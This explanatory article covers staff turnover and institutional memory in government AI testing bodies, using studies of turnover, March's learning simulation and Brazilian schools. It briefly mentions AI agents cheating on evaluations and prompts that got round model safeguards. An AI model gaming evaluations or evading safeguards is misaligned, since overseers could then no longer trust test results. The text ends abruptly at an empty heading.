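# Staff turnover and institutional memory in government oversight of AI

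## What are staff turnover and institutional memory, and which bodies oversee AI?

Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical bodies to test advanced AI systems, and the European Union has given one such body binding rules to enforce. The best known are the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. They compete with AI companies for specialists. Many of their staff hold short appointments, and the bodies are so new that hardly anyone can have worked in one for much more than three years.

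Staff turnover is the share of a body's staff who leave in a year. Institutional memory is what an organisation can still use of its past experience after the people who had that experience have left. A folder of old test results that nobody can interpret therefore adds nothing to it. Researchers have studied how far turnover damages institutional memory, and how that affects government oversight of AI, almost entirely in older agencies and private firms.

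### Measuring turnover

Staff turnover is usually the number of people who left during the year divided by the average number employed. A body of 50 that loses five has a turnover of 10%. Deciding who counts as having left is difficult, especially in government, where people often change posts without leaving the public payroll. Reuters relayed a report in October 2026 that the Trump administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A count of departures from the federal government would miss these moves, even though the centre would have three fewer senior people. It therefore helps to count departures from an organisation separately from moves between posts inside government.

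Tenure is the time a person has spent in a post or an organisation. A vacancy is a post with no permanent holder, even if an acting official fills it. The AI Security Institute lists an interim director on its website, so its top post is vacant under this definition.

Suppose two 50-person testing teams each lose five people in a year. The first loses five junior analysts, months apart, and each has time to train a successor. The second loses, in a single month, the only person who knows how the team built its test for biological-weapons knowledge and the four colleagues who had helped her run it. Turnover is 10% in both teams, but the first only has to recruit replacements, while the second can no longer vouch for the test's results.

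In *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013) noted that earlier research had found no consistent link between a group's overall turnover rate and its performance. They proposed looking at five things the rate leaves out: how good the leavers were, whether they left together or over time, which positions they held, how good the remaining staff are, and how good the newcomers are. Their theory is about organisations in general, not AI agencies in particular, but it gives a reason to distrust a turnover rate on its own, because high turnover can be harmless and low turnover can be very damaging. The rate also fluctuates more in a small body, since one resignation from a team of 20 adds five percentage points.

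### What AI testers know

Oversight capacity is a public body's ability to find out what AI developers and their systems are doing, judge it, and act on that judgment. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an auditor's capacity into resources (people, money, computing), competence (skill and experience in the relevant kind of audit) and access to evidence. A public body can quickly hire a replacement for someone who leaves, but it regains competence only as fast as the new person learns. It can also lose access to evidence if that access depended on the person who left.

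Much of the work consists of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. The models that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Stein and colleagues divide the simplest kind of evaluation, a benchmark, into steps. Testers first choose or build a set of tasks that fits their question. They then run the model on those tasks, which can take a lot of engineering to format the data and connect the tools. Finally, they judge the results and decide whether they need more tests.

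Adversarial testing is harder. Specialists try to draw dangerous or unwanted behaviour out of a model, sometimes seeing only its inputs and outputs ("black-box") and sometimes examining its internal workings ("white-box"). This takes subject experts, such as biologists or security researchers, as well as the machine-learning engineers needed for benchmarks. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists how much labour each kind would take within a few years if the risks proved high. For one model, the estimates ran from one to three people for a week on an automated benchmark to between 10 and 100 people for a month on adversarial testing by experts.

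Running the test is often easier than interpreting the result. A low score may mean the model is weak, but it may also mean the instructions were unclear, a software tool failed halfway through, the model refused tasks it could have done, or the testers gave it too few attempts. A tester who has watched many runs will often suspect one of these problems before they can say why. High scores can also mislead. The research blog on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has a post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

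Overseers also have to read the safety evidence that developers produce about their own models. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US centre in 2024, complained in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), that companies each make up their own practices, call them "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its faults) and publish the result. Without a common standard, a reader has to work out which version of the model the company tested, who did the testing and for how long, and what outcome would have counted as a failure. Asking the company is often the quickest way to find out, and it helps to know which engineer has the answer and will give it frankly.

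Much of this institutional memory can be written down, including test questions, code, settings, logs, the reasons for past decisions and lists of company contacts. NIST has published guidance on the statistics of evaluations (AI 800-3). It also has a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person do something, which is open for comment until February 2027. AISI releases many of its testing tools, including its Inspect software, for anyone to use.

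Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. Some of it would be easy to record. A team could explain in ten minutes why it rejected an earlier version of a test, but usually nobody takes the time. Other parts, such as a sense that a score looks wrong or a company engineer's trust in a particular official, cannot be captured in a document however much time anyone has. Written records also go out of date faster in AI oversight than in most fields. A test that challenged the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026, and staff then need to know how to build the next one.

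### The three bodies

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its present name apparently follows from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026. According to the Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence*, that order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assesses foreign systems and helps with standards.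 In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Neither companies nor federal agencies have any legal duty to heed CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire; its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed dropping the cap and then withdrew the proposal.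 The centre's place in government has become less clear. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; Reich saw the change from "Safety" to "Security" as branding and saw no deeper shift behind it. AISI tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds and conducts AI safety research. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It too lacks direct regulatory powers, and its early access to new models depends on the companies' cooperation. Transformer nonetheless considers it the more influential of the two and says it has a role in the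 work of other British agencies.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has kept its original name. It enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a divided system in which national market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how model providers can meet their binding duties. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from providers, evaluate models and impose fines. It keeps these powers when staff leave, but using them well requires people who can tell a sound answer from an evasive one. CAISI and AISI depend even more on such people, because companies have no duty to listen to these bodies and will do so mainly if they think the testers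 are knowledgeable.

### Forms of employment

A career official holds an open-ended post and normally stays when the government changes. A probationary employee is still in a trial period for such a post, usually a year or two in the US civil service, and has much weaker protection against dismissal. A new body can lose much of its staff if probationary employees are cut, because many of them may be recent hires. Reich joined the US institute in April 2024 as roughly its fifth member, and most of the others came later, so almost nobody there had completed a year in early 2025. When the new administration began cutting probationary employees across the government, he worried that it might unintentionally gut the institute. As of March 2025, the cuts had not reached the institute, as far as he knew.

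People on fixed-term contracts, such as technical specialists at the EU AI Office, leave on a known date unless their employer renews the contract or makes it permanent. Political appointees, such as Lutnick, usually leave when the government that appointed them does.

A secondee is on a temporary posting from another organisation and has a right to return to it or expects to. Reich was one in practice, because Stanford paid him while he worked as a full-time federal employee. He left on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but he was using his sabbatical to do the job, did not know what would happen to the institute, and had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching. Such arrangements let an agency with a small budget bring in people it could not otherwise afford, but the agency largely does not decide how long they stay.

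In rotation, unlike secondment, an employer moves its own staff between posts on a schedule or after a maximum term. The "revolving door" is the movement of people in either direction between a regulator and the industry it oversees. AISI's chief technology officer, for instance, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Some governments impose a cooling-off period, during which people who have left public office may not take certain jobs or make certain contacts.

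### How many people oversight takes

In 2024 Stein and colleagues estimated how large a public body for auditing advanced AI would need to be, based on how many people US agencies used to oversee other risky industries. They divided each agency's auditing staff by its industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry that year. Aviation had about 1,800 staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars, which would mean about 720 people for AI.

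| Field of oversight (US) | Auditing staff | Rescaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |

Private auditors do most of the checking in accounting, telecoms devices and securities ratings, and the public bodies in those fields needed about 30 people or fewer, both before and after rescaling. Stein and colleagues concluded that if AI remained risky and dominated by a few companies, a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff.

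They called these figures rough, and the nuclear row is a clear example. It is based on 36 people and an estimated US market for nuclear-plant cybersecurity of $0.36 billion. Scaling up from such a small market turns a modest team into an estimate of well over a thousand staff. (Dividing the two numbers gives 100 staff per billion dollars, but the paper's appendix lists 67.) They also acknowledge that the need for audits doesn't have to grow with revenue, since a handful of companies selling ten times as much may still release the same number of models. The aviation and medical figures are more reliable, and even the lower of the two is at least 100 people.

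AISI's technical staff of more than 100 falls within the medical-device range. CAISI, the US centre, is much smaller, and Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times its size. The gap with aviation is partly due to a narrower job. Reich recalled that the US institute took pains to insist that it did not certify models as safe. But a single departure can also do more harm in a smaller body, because only one person in a team of a few dozen may know a given procedure, while several of the 1,800 aviation staff usually will.

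## How do departures destroy knowledge, and when do newcomers help?

When a tester leaves a government AI body, the body keeps the code and shared folders but loses whatever the tester knew and didn't record there. It also loses the use of anything in the folders that colleagues can't understand without help. New recruits rarely have that knowledge, but they bring their own ideas, and under some conditions an organisation learns more with a modest flow of newcomers than with none.

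### What leaves with a person

Unwritten skill is lost as soon as the person who has it leaves. A successor can follow the instructions for an evaluation exactly and still miss, thousands of lines into a log, the point where a broken tool stopped the model from getting any further. For *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (2017), Corbett, Grube and colleagues interviewed a Tasmanian official whose department had written guides to collaboration between agencies. The official thought that people who hadn't "lived it and breathed it" understood such guides only as concepts. Training replaces some of the lost skill, but only while the trainees stay. Pollitt's *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) quotes an employee of an American firm that had trained its teams intensively in quality management. The employee said "that money is gone now" after new teams arrived without the training.

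The reasons behind past decisions are easier to lose without noticing. A published evaluation names the test the team used but seldom the ones it tried and dropped. Suppose a team abandons a chemistry test because the answers have turned up on a public website, and the only person who remembers this leaves. Two years later a new colleague finds the test in a folder, thinks it is good, and reports a high score that means very little. Pollitt thought the move from paper to electronic files had made such mistakes more likely. Officials often need to know why and in what circumstances a document was written to judge how far to trust it, and electronic files lose that context more often.

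Contacts are hard to hand over because a successor has to build trust with them again. Turnover on one side also makes work for the other. Pollitt quotes a manager at a British agency who had to make the same case for funding every year because the parent department's staff kept changing. An engineer at an AI company who has to explain the same system to a third new official may start giving shorter answers, and where testing is voluntary, the official can't require more detail.

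Unfinished work is the least likely to be written down. Someone who leaves halfway through an evaluation knows which runs failed for mundane reasons, which odd result needs repeating, and what the company has promised to send next week. Most people would leave writing this up until the end. A representative of a British industry body told Corbett and colleagues that nobody there saw the need to record a recently cancelled housing policy, because it was "all fresh in our brains".

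### Institutional amnesia

Pollitt described a wider problem, institutional amnesia, in which public bodies were becoming less able, and less willing, to use relevant past experience. Officials may never record what happened, or they may lose the records or keep them where nobody can get at them quickly. Even when the records are complete and easy to reach, people may not think to look. A departure can cause any of these problems, since the person who leaves may have been the one who took the notes or knew they existed.

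Pollitt asked a senior European Commission official why the planners of some new programmes had made so little use of evaluations of earlier ones. She said the Commission had plenty of archives, but staff had no time to read them, and senior people moved so often that some of their staff didn't know the records were there. Ambitious officials expected to move about every three years, and a reputation for deep expertise in one subject was as likely to hold them back as to help. In a similar lapse on a smaller scale, Tasmanian government officials finished a plan on family violence before one of them remembered that an earlier bushfire task force had left a checklist that would have been useful.

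Pollitt's closest parallel to an AI testing body is OFTEL, the regulator that the British government set up when it privatised the telephone network. It was fairly new and oversaw a technical industry. Drawing on a study by Hall, Scott and Hood, Pollitt describes an office that went from issue to issue with high turnover, poor minutes and haphazard filing of emails, although one might expect such a regulator to care about precedent. At times its outside consultants were its best substitute for institutional memory.

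Pollitt blamed four trends for the problem: constant reorganisation, changes in how offices store records, the decline of lifelong public careers, and management fashions that treat the past as irrelevant. Departures do more damage where the other three trends are also present. Someone who leaves a stable office with good files takes less knowledge away than someone who leaves just after a merger and a change of software. Pollitt's evidence consists mostly of interviews and anecdotes, and he said that nobody could estimate how widespread the problem was.

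In *Explaining institutional amnesia in government*, Stark (2019) used cases from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK to examine why some agencies forget more than others. His explanation includes individuals and their surroundings as well as formal record-keeping systems. According to a summary by Katsonis (2019), his interviewees repeatedly stressed the importance of storytellers, people who could recount each past crisis and what the inquiry into it had concluded. An agency loses more institutional memory when a storyteller leaves than it does in an average departure.

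Some forgetting is useful. Stark, in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, asks how much amnesia is enough, because officials who remember too much may refuse to retry something that failed once. Pollitt agreed that remembering everything would also be harmful.

### Memory outside the agency

Corbett and colleagues accept that officials forget, but they argue that Pollitt and others treat memory as "static", a single record held in a department's files. In their "dynamic" account, memory consists of stories that people keep telling and revising, and many of those people work outside the department. Documents still matter, but they gain meaning when someone uses them to explain what happened. The contrast is a little unfair to Pollitt, who also complained that agencies undervalued the unwritten knowledge of long-serving staff. Their main disagreement is over how much an agency can recover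 from people it doesn't employ.

They interviewed 40 people about four policies in three countries. The British case was a plan to make all new homes zero-carbon by 2016, which the government dropped a year before it was due to take effect. The Zero Carbon Hub, a non-profit funded jointly by government and industry, had done much of the technical work. When the Hub closed, its former director set up a company that continued much of this work with the same senior people. A former senior civil servant thought one should expect to find the memory there, since ambitious civil servants pride themselves on learning an area and then quickly moving on.

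In New Zealand, five justice agencies pooled staff in a shared secretariat with regular meetings and formal papers. One manager there believed that good procedures could outlast the people who ran them, "so long as everybody doesn't change at once".

The fourth case, from the Australian state of Victoria, is less encouraging. The state required every home and business to have a smart electricity meter and left installation to the distributors. Costs rose, customers protested, and the state's auditor-general criticised the lack of public leadership. A consumer advocate said, "The industry has all the expertise. The government doesn't. The regulator doesn't."

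An AI testing body has a network too, made up of allied institutes, universities, contractors and the AI companies. If a tester leaves AISI, a former collaborator elsewhere may well remember why they designed a test as they did. But the companies whose models the body tests will hold some of the best memories. If a new official wants to know what a company promised during the last round of testing, that company may be the only one able to say, and it has an interest in the answer. Corbett and colleagues warn in general terms that people with a stake in one version of a story may keep a bad memory alive, and that good stories fade just as old files do. Shared memory therefore suits a housing ministry better than it suits an overseer, which needs at least some memory of its own to check what the others tell it.

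The two camps have since moved closer. Dennis Grube, one of Corbett's co-authors, criticised Pollitt's list of causes for seeming to recommend turning back time, in a talk reported by CSaP, a science and policy centre at Cambridge. By 2023 Stark was working with two of Corbett's other co-authors, Heather Lovell and Rodney Scott, on how governments forget (Futurum Careers, *How and why do governments forget?*, 2023).

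### How exits and growth thin out experience

An agency's exit rate gives a rough estimate of how many of its staff are experienced. Suppose a fraction q of the staff leaves each year, the agency replaces them all, and everyone is equally likely to leave regardless of tenure. Of the people employed two years ago, a fraction (1−q) remained after one year and (1−q)² remain now. Since the agency is still the same size, (1−q)² is also the share of today's staff with at least two years' service. That share is 81% at an exit rate of 10%, 64% at 20%, and 42% at 35%.

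If the agency also grows by a fraction g each year, the survivors' share of the staff falls to ((1−q)/(1+g))².

| Yearly exit rate | No growth | 25% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 64% | 44% |
| 10% | 81% | 52% | 36% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 28% |
| 35% | 42% | 27% | 19% |

Fast growth lowers the share of experienced staff, just as departures do. An agency that loses nobody but grows by 25% a year has the same share, 64%, as one that stays the same size and loses a fifth of its people every year.

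The growing agency has more training to do, though, than the one that only replaces its leavers. Suppose an agency of 50 loses 20% of its staff each year. After two years, 32 of the original staff remain, whether or not the agency has grown. Without growth, they work with 18 newer colleagues. With 50% annual growth, the agency has about 112 people, and some 80 of them are newcomers who need training. Growth leaves the experienced staff much less time for each newcomer, although it doesn't itself remove any knowledge. If the newcomers stay, the growing agency ends up with more experienced staff than it started with, while the other agency does not.

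Grube cited real exit rates from a report by the Institute for Government, a British think tank. In 2016–17, departments lost between 10% and 45% of their senior civil servants. If those rates held for two years, between 30% and 81% of a department's senior staff would have at least two years' service there. Many of those who left presumably took jobs elsewhere in government, but that does little to help the department they left.

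The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave is often false. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, found that many employees of the federal office that examines banks left in their first ten years of service, few left in the next ten, and more left as pensions became available. But the formula is fairly robust to this. In an agency of constant size with a steady 20% exit rate, the share with two years' service would be 80% if all the leavers were in their first year, and 60% if none were. The formula gives 64%. It can't show whether the people who left were the ones others relied on.

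It also doesn't show how many people share a particular piece of knowledge. At a 20% exit rate, the only person who understands a procedure has a 36% chance of leaving within two years. If three people understand it and their departures are independent, the chance of losing all three in that time is under 5%. A reorganisation or a rival employer that hires a whole team removes that protection, which is why the New Zealand manager worried about everybody changing at once.

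### When newcomers raise knowledge

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents a computer simulation in which newcomers can improve what an organisation knows, even though each of them knows less than the person they replace.

1. Reality is a list of 30 facts, each of which has the value +1 or −1 at random.
2. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact: +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The beliefs start out random, so on average people know nothing.
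3. The organisation has a "code", its official view of every fact, which stands for its rules, procedures and norms. The code begins at 0 throughout.
4. In each period, wherever the code has a view that differs from a person's, that person adopts it with probability p₁. This is the rate of socialisation.
5. In the same period, the code moves towards the majority view of those people who are right about more facts than the code is. If k more of them disagree with the code than agree with it, the chance that the code changes is 1−(1−p₂)^k. With p₂ at 0.5, a margin of one person gives a 50% chance and a margin of three gives 87.5%.
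6. To add turnover, March has each person leave with probability p₃ in each period, and a recruit with random beliefs takes the place.
7. To add turbulence, he has each fact flip to its opposite with probability p₄.

With no turnover and no turbulence, people's beliefs and the code gradually become the same, including some beliefs that are false. Learning then stops, because the code can improve only by drawing on people whose beliefs differ from it. The code ends up most accurate when people adopt it slowly and it changes quickly, because someone who is right about something then has time to influence it before conforming.

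Turnover always lowers the average person's knowledge in the model, since recruits know less than the people they replace. Its effect on the code depends on p₁, the rate at which people adopt the code. When they adopt it slowly, turnover makes the code less accurate, because people leave before they have learned much and staff already disagree enough for the code to be improved. When they adopt it quickly (March used a rate of 0.9), moderate turnover makes the code more accurate, because established staff mostly repeat what it already contains, while a recruit is occasionally right where it is wrong.

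The case for newcomers is stronger when the facts change over time. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period, so a fact that is true today has a 28% chance of being false 20 periods later. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then grew less accurate until it was no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to point out that the world had changed. When each person had a 10% chance of leaving in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

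Later work has mostly refined these results. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* makes the simulation more realistic and also finds that low levels of turnover help, partly by offsetting the harm of fast socialisation. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) derives the results mathematically for a simpler version of the model. It finds that no turnover is best when the code learns quickly from better-informed people, but the highest turnover is best when the code learns slowly and people conform quickly, because otherwise the code and the people get stuck with the same errors.

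Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, varied how much people know at the start. They confirmed March's finding that slow conformity is better when people's initial knowledge is at least as good as he had assumed. When it was much worse, adopting the code quickly led to more knowledge. A testing body that has only just learned how to run its evaluations may therefore do better to teach newcomers its methods promptly than to wait for them to improve those methods.

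March's numbers can't be used as a turnover target for a real agency. A "period" in the simulation has no fixed length, so a 10% chance of leaving per period doesn't translate into losing 10% of staff a year. The simulation also fills every post immediately and at no cost. More seriously, nobody in it ever observes reality. AI testers do so whenever they run a test, so a veteran whose old method gives absurd results on a new model can discover without a recruit's help that the method no longer works. Turnover should therefore matter less in an organisation that checks its beliefs against evidence.

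Recruits to AI bodies also differ from those in March's simulation, because someone from a leading company probably knows more about current models than many existing staff. But the simulated recruits helped by adding variety, and March noted that this benefit would shrink if the organisation chose recruits whose beliefs were close to its code. A testing body that hires everyone from the same few companies and university departments gets up-to-date knowledge but relatively little variety.

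### Why officials bother to learn

People in March's simulation learn regardless of whether they expect to stay. In Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), learning is a choice that takes effort. Their model is a two-period game between a legislature and an official. The official is either a "zealot", who cares what policy achieves, or a "slacker", who cares only about material rewards, and the legislature can't tell which.

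The legislature first decides how much discretion to allow by setting limits on the policies the official may choose. The official then decides whether to become an expert, at a cost of c. Chance events push the policy's outcome up or down, and an expert can foresee them and adjust, while a non-expert has to guess. After the first period, the official can leave for a job that pays more (w, against government pay of r) or try to stay. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability ρ, the security of tenure. The legislature then sets the limits again, knowing whether the official became an expert.

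Rearranged a little, the condition for a zealot to become an expert is

a + ρ[b − (w − r)] > c

where a is what expertise is worth to the official in the first period, and b is what the official gains in the second by being there to use it, with an expert's wider discretion, instead of leaving the decisions to a successor. Gailmard and Patty assume that a is smaller than c, so nobody becomes an expert for the sake of one period.

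Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10, a is 6, b is 9 and the pay gap is 2. The official becomes an expert if 6 + 7ρ is more than 10, which requires a better than 57% chance of being able to stay. If the pay gap widens to 4, the chance has to be above 80%. If it widens to 5, even a guaranteed post isn't enough. Taking away discretion has the same effect because it reduces b. If b falls to 2 and the pay gap is still 2, staying is worth no more than the outside pay, so job security makes no difference.

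In this model, slackers never become experts and leave as soon as they can. Either nobody learns, everybody leaves, and officials carry out simple instructions, or the zealots learn the job, stay, and have some freedom to follow their own views. Politicians can't have experts without views, and those who disagree strongly enough with their officials will prefer to give them no discretion and do without the expertise. A body whose recruits nearly all believe in its mission faces a less obvious risk. Each recruit knows that a successor will probably care just as much, and so has less reason to stay and learn.

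Gailmard and Patty point out that the argument covers only skills worth more inside the agency than outside. An AI tester has good reason to get better at machine learning even on a one-year contract, because that skill is useful in other jobs. The tester has much less reason to spend a month learning how the agency's old tests work, what its legal powers are, or what a company told it two years ago. Short and insecure posts could therefore produce a staff that is technically strong but knows little about its own institution.

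Cameron and colleagues extend the theory to agencies whose skills private employers want. In these agencies, slackers and zealots both train and win promotion, but then the slackers leave for industry while the zealots stay for less money. In one of their worked examples, managers who stay earn about 18% less than they could outside. They illustrate the difference between agencies with two US Treasury offices. In 2011, 4.6% of staff left government from the office that ran bond auctions, where few other employers wanted their skills, compared with 8.7% from the office that examined banks. AI testing bodies resemble the bank examiners. They can expect to train people for industry, and their practical problem is keeping enough of the committed ones.

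March's case for turnover and Gailmard and Patty's case for secure posts are compatible as long as people leave by choice. An agency can offer open-ended jobs and still get a regular supply of newcomers as some staff leave. If it instead ends everyone's contract after a few years, it lowers ρ for all its staff, including those who would have stayed and learned the most.

### Is old knowledge about AI worth keeping?

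One might object that AI changes too fast for much of this to matter. Someone who joined a testing body in 2024 learned about models that hardly anyone uses now, and a recruit who spent last month working with the newest ones may be more useful. Business writers once made a similar claim about organisations in general. Pollitt quotes the founding handbook of "re-engineering", a 1990s management fashion, which recommended starting again with a clean sheet of paper and said that how people did things yesterday didn't matter.

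The objection is right that much of what testers know goes out of date. Benchmark questions lose their value once every new model can answer them. Knowledge of the prompts that got round a particular model's safeguards, the quirks of an old software tool, and what counts as a high score also loses its value over time. A body loses little when someone with mainly this kind of knowledge leaves, and it may be worse off keeping such a person for their experience than hiring someone new.

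Knowledge of how tests mislead lasts longer, because the causes of misleading results have little to do with any one model. Mistakes such as unclear instructions or too few attempts made a weak model look weaker in 2024, and they can still make a strong one look safe. Knowledge of how companies respond to oversight also lasts longer. A company with a launch date has a reason to want testing finished quickly, whichever model it is launching. An official who has been through several launches knows which requests to make early and remembers whether the company fixed what it said it would last time.

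March's simulation can't represent this difference, because every fact in it is equally likely to change, but a rough calculation can. Suppose that two-thirds of what a tester knows concerns particular models and tests, and that half of this knowledge goes out of date each year, while the remaining third loses only 5% a year. After three years, about 37% of the original knowledge is still good, and more than three-quarters of that is the durable kind. The objection is then right that most of a veteran's knowledge has expired, but wrong that the veteran has nothing to teach. These figures are invented, but any similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.

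Pollitt replied that governments keep facing the same problems, and that knowing some history makes officials less likely to believe every claim that something is new. AI companies often make such claims, and some are true, so it is valuable to have someone who remembers which earlier claims turned out to be true.

Experience can also mislead. A company that was frank with testers under one head of safety may not be under the next. A Tasmanian official warned Corbett and colleagues about coworkers who remember trying something ten years ago and are sure it still won't work. Similarly, a veteran AI tester might see no point in testing for a dangerous ability because models didn't have it two years ago.

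Successors can usually tell whether an inherited lesson is still useful if they know the reason behind it. A successor who is told only "We don't run that test" can only obey or ignore the advice. If the successor also knows that the models of the time couldn't use the software, a few minutes with a current model will show whether that reason still holds.

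## Do public bodies perform worse when officials leave or are transferred?

Public bodies often perform worse when officials leave or are transferred, but the harm is hard to measure, and nearly all the careful measurements come from schools, clinics and purchasing offices. In Brazil, pupils' test scores fell in towns where a new party won the mayor's office and replaced school staff. In the United States, military research contracts led to fewer patents when a manager in the awarding office had died shortly before. The evidence on transfers between government posts is weaker because those transfers are rarely random.

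### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing agencies' turnover with their performance can't by itself show that lost knowledge makes their work worse, because poor performance can also cause departures. People tend to leave badly run offices, and the director of a failing project may resign because it is failing.

The same comparison can make turnover look harmless when it isn't. A testing body with an excellent reputation will attract job offers for its staff, so it may lose more people than a mediocre one. Some departures also raise average performance. Suppose nine of an agency's ten inspectors each find 20 faults a year and the tenth finds two, an average of 18.2. If a newcomer who finds 14 replaces the tenth, the average rises to 19.4. If the newcomer replaces one of the other nine instead, it falls to 17.6.

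Some offices also have harder jobs than others. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) compares US federal agencies that buy services and building works. In staff surveys, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked highest for competence, and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice ranked lowest. Yet the two lowest-ranked agencies had better records on delays and cost overruns, apparently because NASA and the nuclear regulator buy more complicated things. Comparing the agencies without accounting for this difference would wrongly suggest that competence makes contracts go worse.

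Researchers therefore look for departures unrelated to how well the office was working. Narrow elections and unexpected deaths have proved useful. The US federal job cuts of 2025 will be harder to use, despite their size, because the administration deliberately cut some agencies much more deeply than others.

### Brazilian schools after a narrow election

Brazil's municipal governments run about two-thirds of the country's primary schools and hire their staff. Politicians appoint around 60% of headmasters in these schools. About a third of the teachers work on contracts without job security. The rest have passed an exam and have tenure, though the municipality can still move them to another school.

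*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) examines what happens to pupils when the mayor's party changes. It compares towns where the ruling party barely lost an election with towns where it barely won. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Comparing all towns that changed party with all those that didn't would be less reliable, because voters are more likely to vote out a party when services are already getting worse.

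The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. For each town, they subtracted the strongest rival's vote share from the ruling party's. They fitted one line relating test scores to this margin for towns where the ruling party won, and another for towns where it lost. The gap between the two lines at a margin of zero is the estimated effect of a change in ruling party on test scores.

This method works only if parties can't rig close races. A 2018 version of the paper, which describes the design in detail, reports no sign of ruling parties bunching just above a vote margin of zero. Of 42 town characteristics measured a year before the election, only one jumped at zero, about what chance would produce. The sample had 2,500 municipalities for the 2008 elections and 3,114 for 2012, though only the closer races entered each estimate. New mayors took office in January and pupils sat a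 national exam in November, so the scores reflect about eleven months under the new party.

| Effect of a narrow change of party, one year after the election | Schools the municipality runs | Other schools in the same towns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of headmasters new to the school | up 28 percentage points | no detectable change |
| Share of teachers new to the school | up 11 points | up 1 point, within the range of chance |
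| Fourth-grade test scores | down 0.08 standard deviations | no significant fall |
| Eighth-grade test scores | down 0.05 standard deviations | no significant fall |

A fall of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. That is small for one child, but it applies to every school the municipality runs. Akhtari and colleagues estimate that the fall is roughly a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

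The right-hand column is the most persuasive part of the study, because a local recession or a crime wave would have hurt pupils in state-run schools too, and those pupils' scores didn't measurably fall. For eighth-graders, though, the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two kinds of school differed. Money doesn't explain the fall either, because the share of the budget that went to education rose for a while after a change of party. Nor does ideology, since scores fell whether the left or the right had won. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

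It is less clear how much of the damage comes from turnover itself. The new headmasters had 1.8 years less experience in the job, about a third below the average, and fewer of the teachers had degrees, which suggests that some posts went to political friends. By the authors' estimate, these differences don't account for the whole fall. Staff in towns that had changed party also reported less teacher training, fewer meetings and less collaboration, as one would expect if turnover had separated people who had learned to work together. If the change of headmaster explained the whole fall, each extra replacement would have lowered pupils' scores by about 0.29 standard deviations (0.08 divided by 0.28). Since many teachers moved at the same time, the true effect of losing a headmaster is probably much smaller.

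In poorer towns, a change of party raised the share of new headmasters by 39 percentage points, compared with 13 in richer ones. If replacing staff caused the fall in scores, scores should have fallen much further in poorer towns, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference. They suggest that scores in poor towns had less room to fall, and that harm may not grow in proportion to the number of people replaced. Either explanation could be right, but the researchers tested neither.

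In towns that changed party in the 2008 elections, scores still looked lower three and five years later, although those estimates were too noisy to rule out no effect. If the new teams had disrupted schools at first and then run them better, scores would have been higher by then.

### Worse service before the new team arrives

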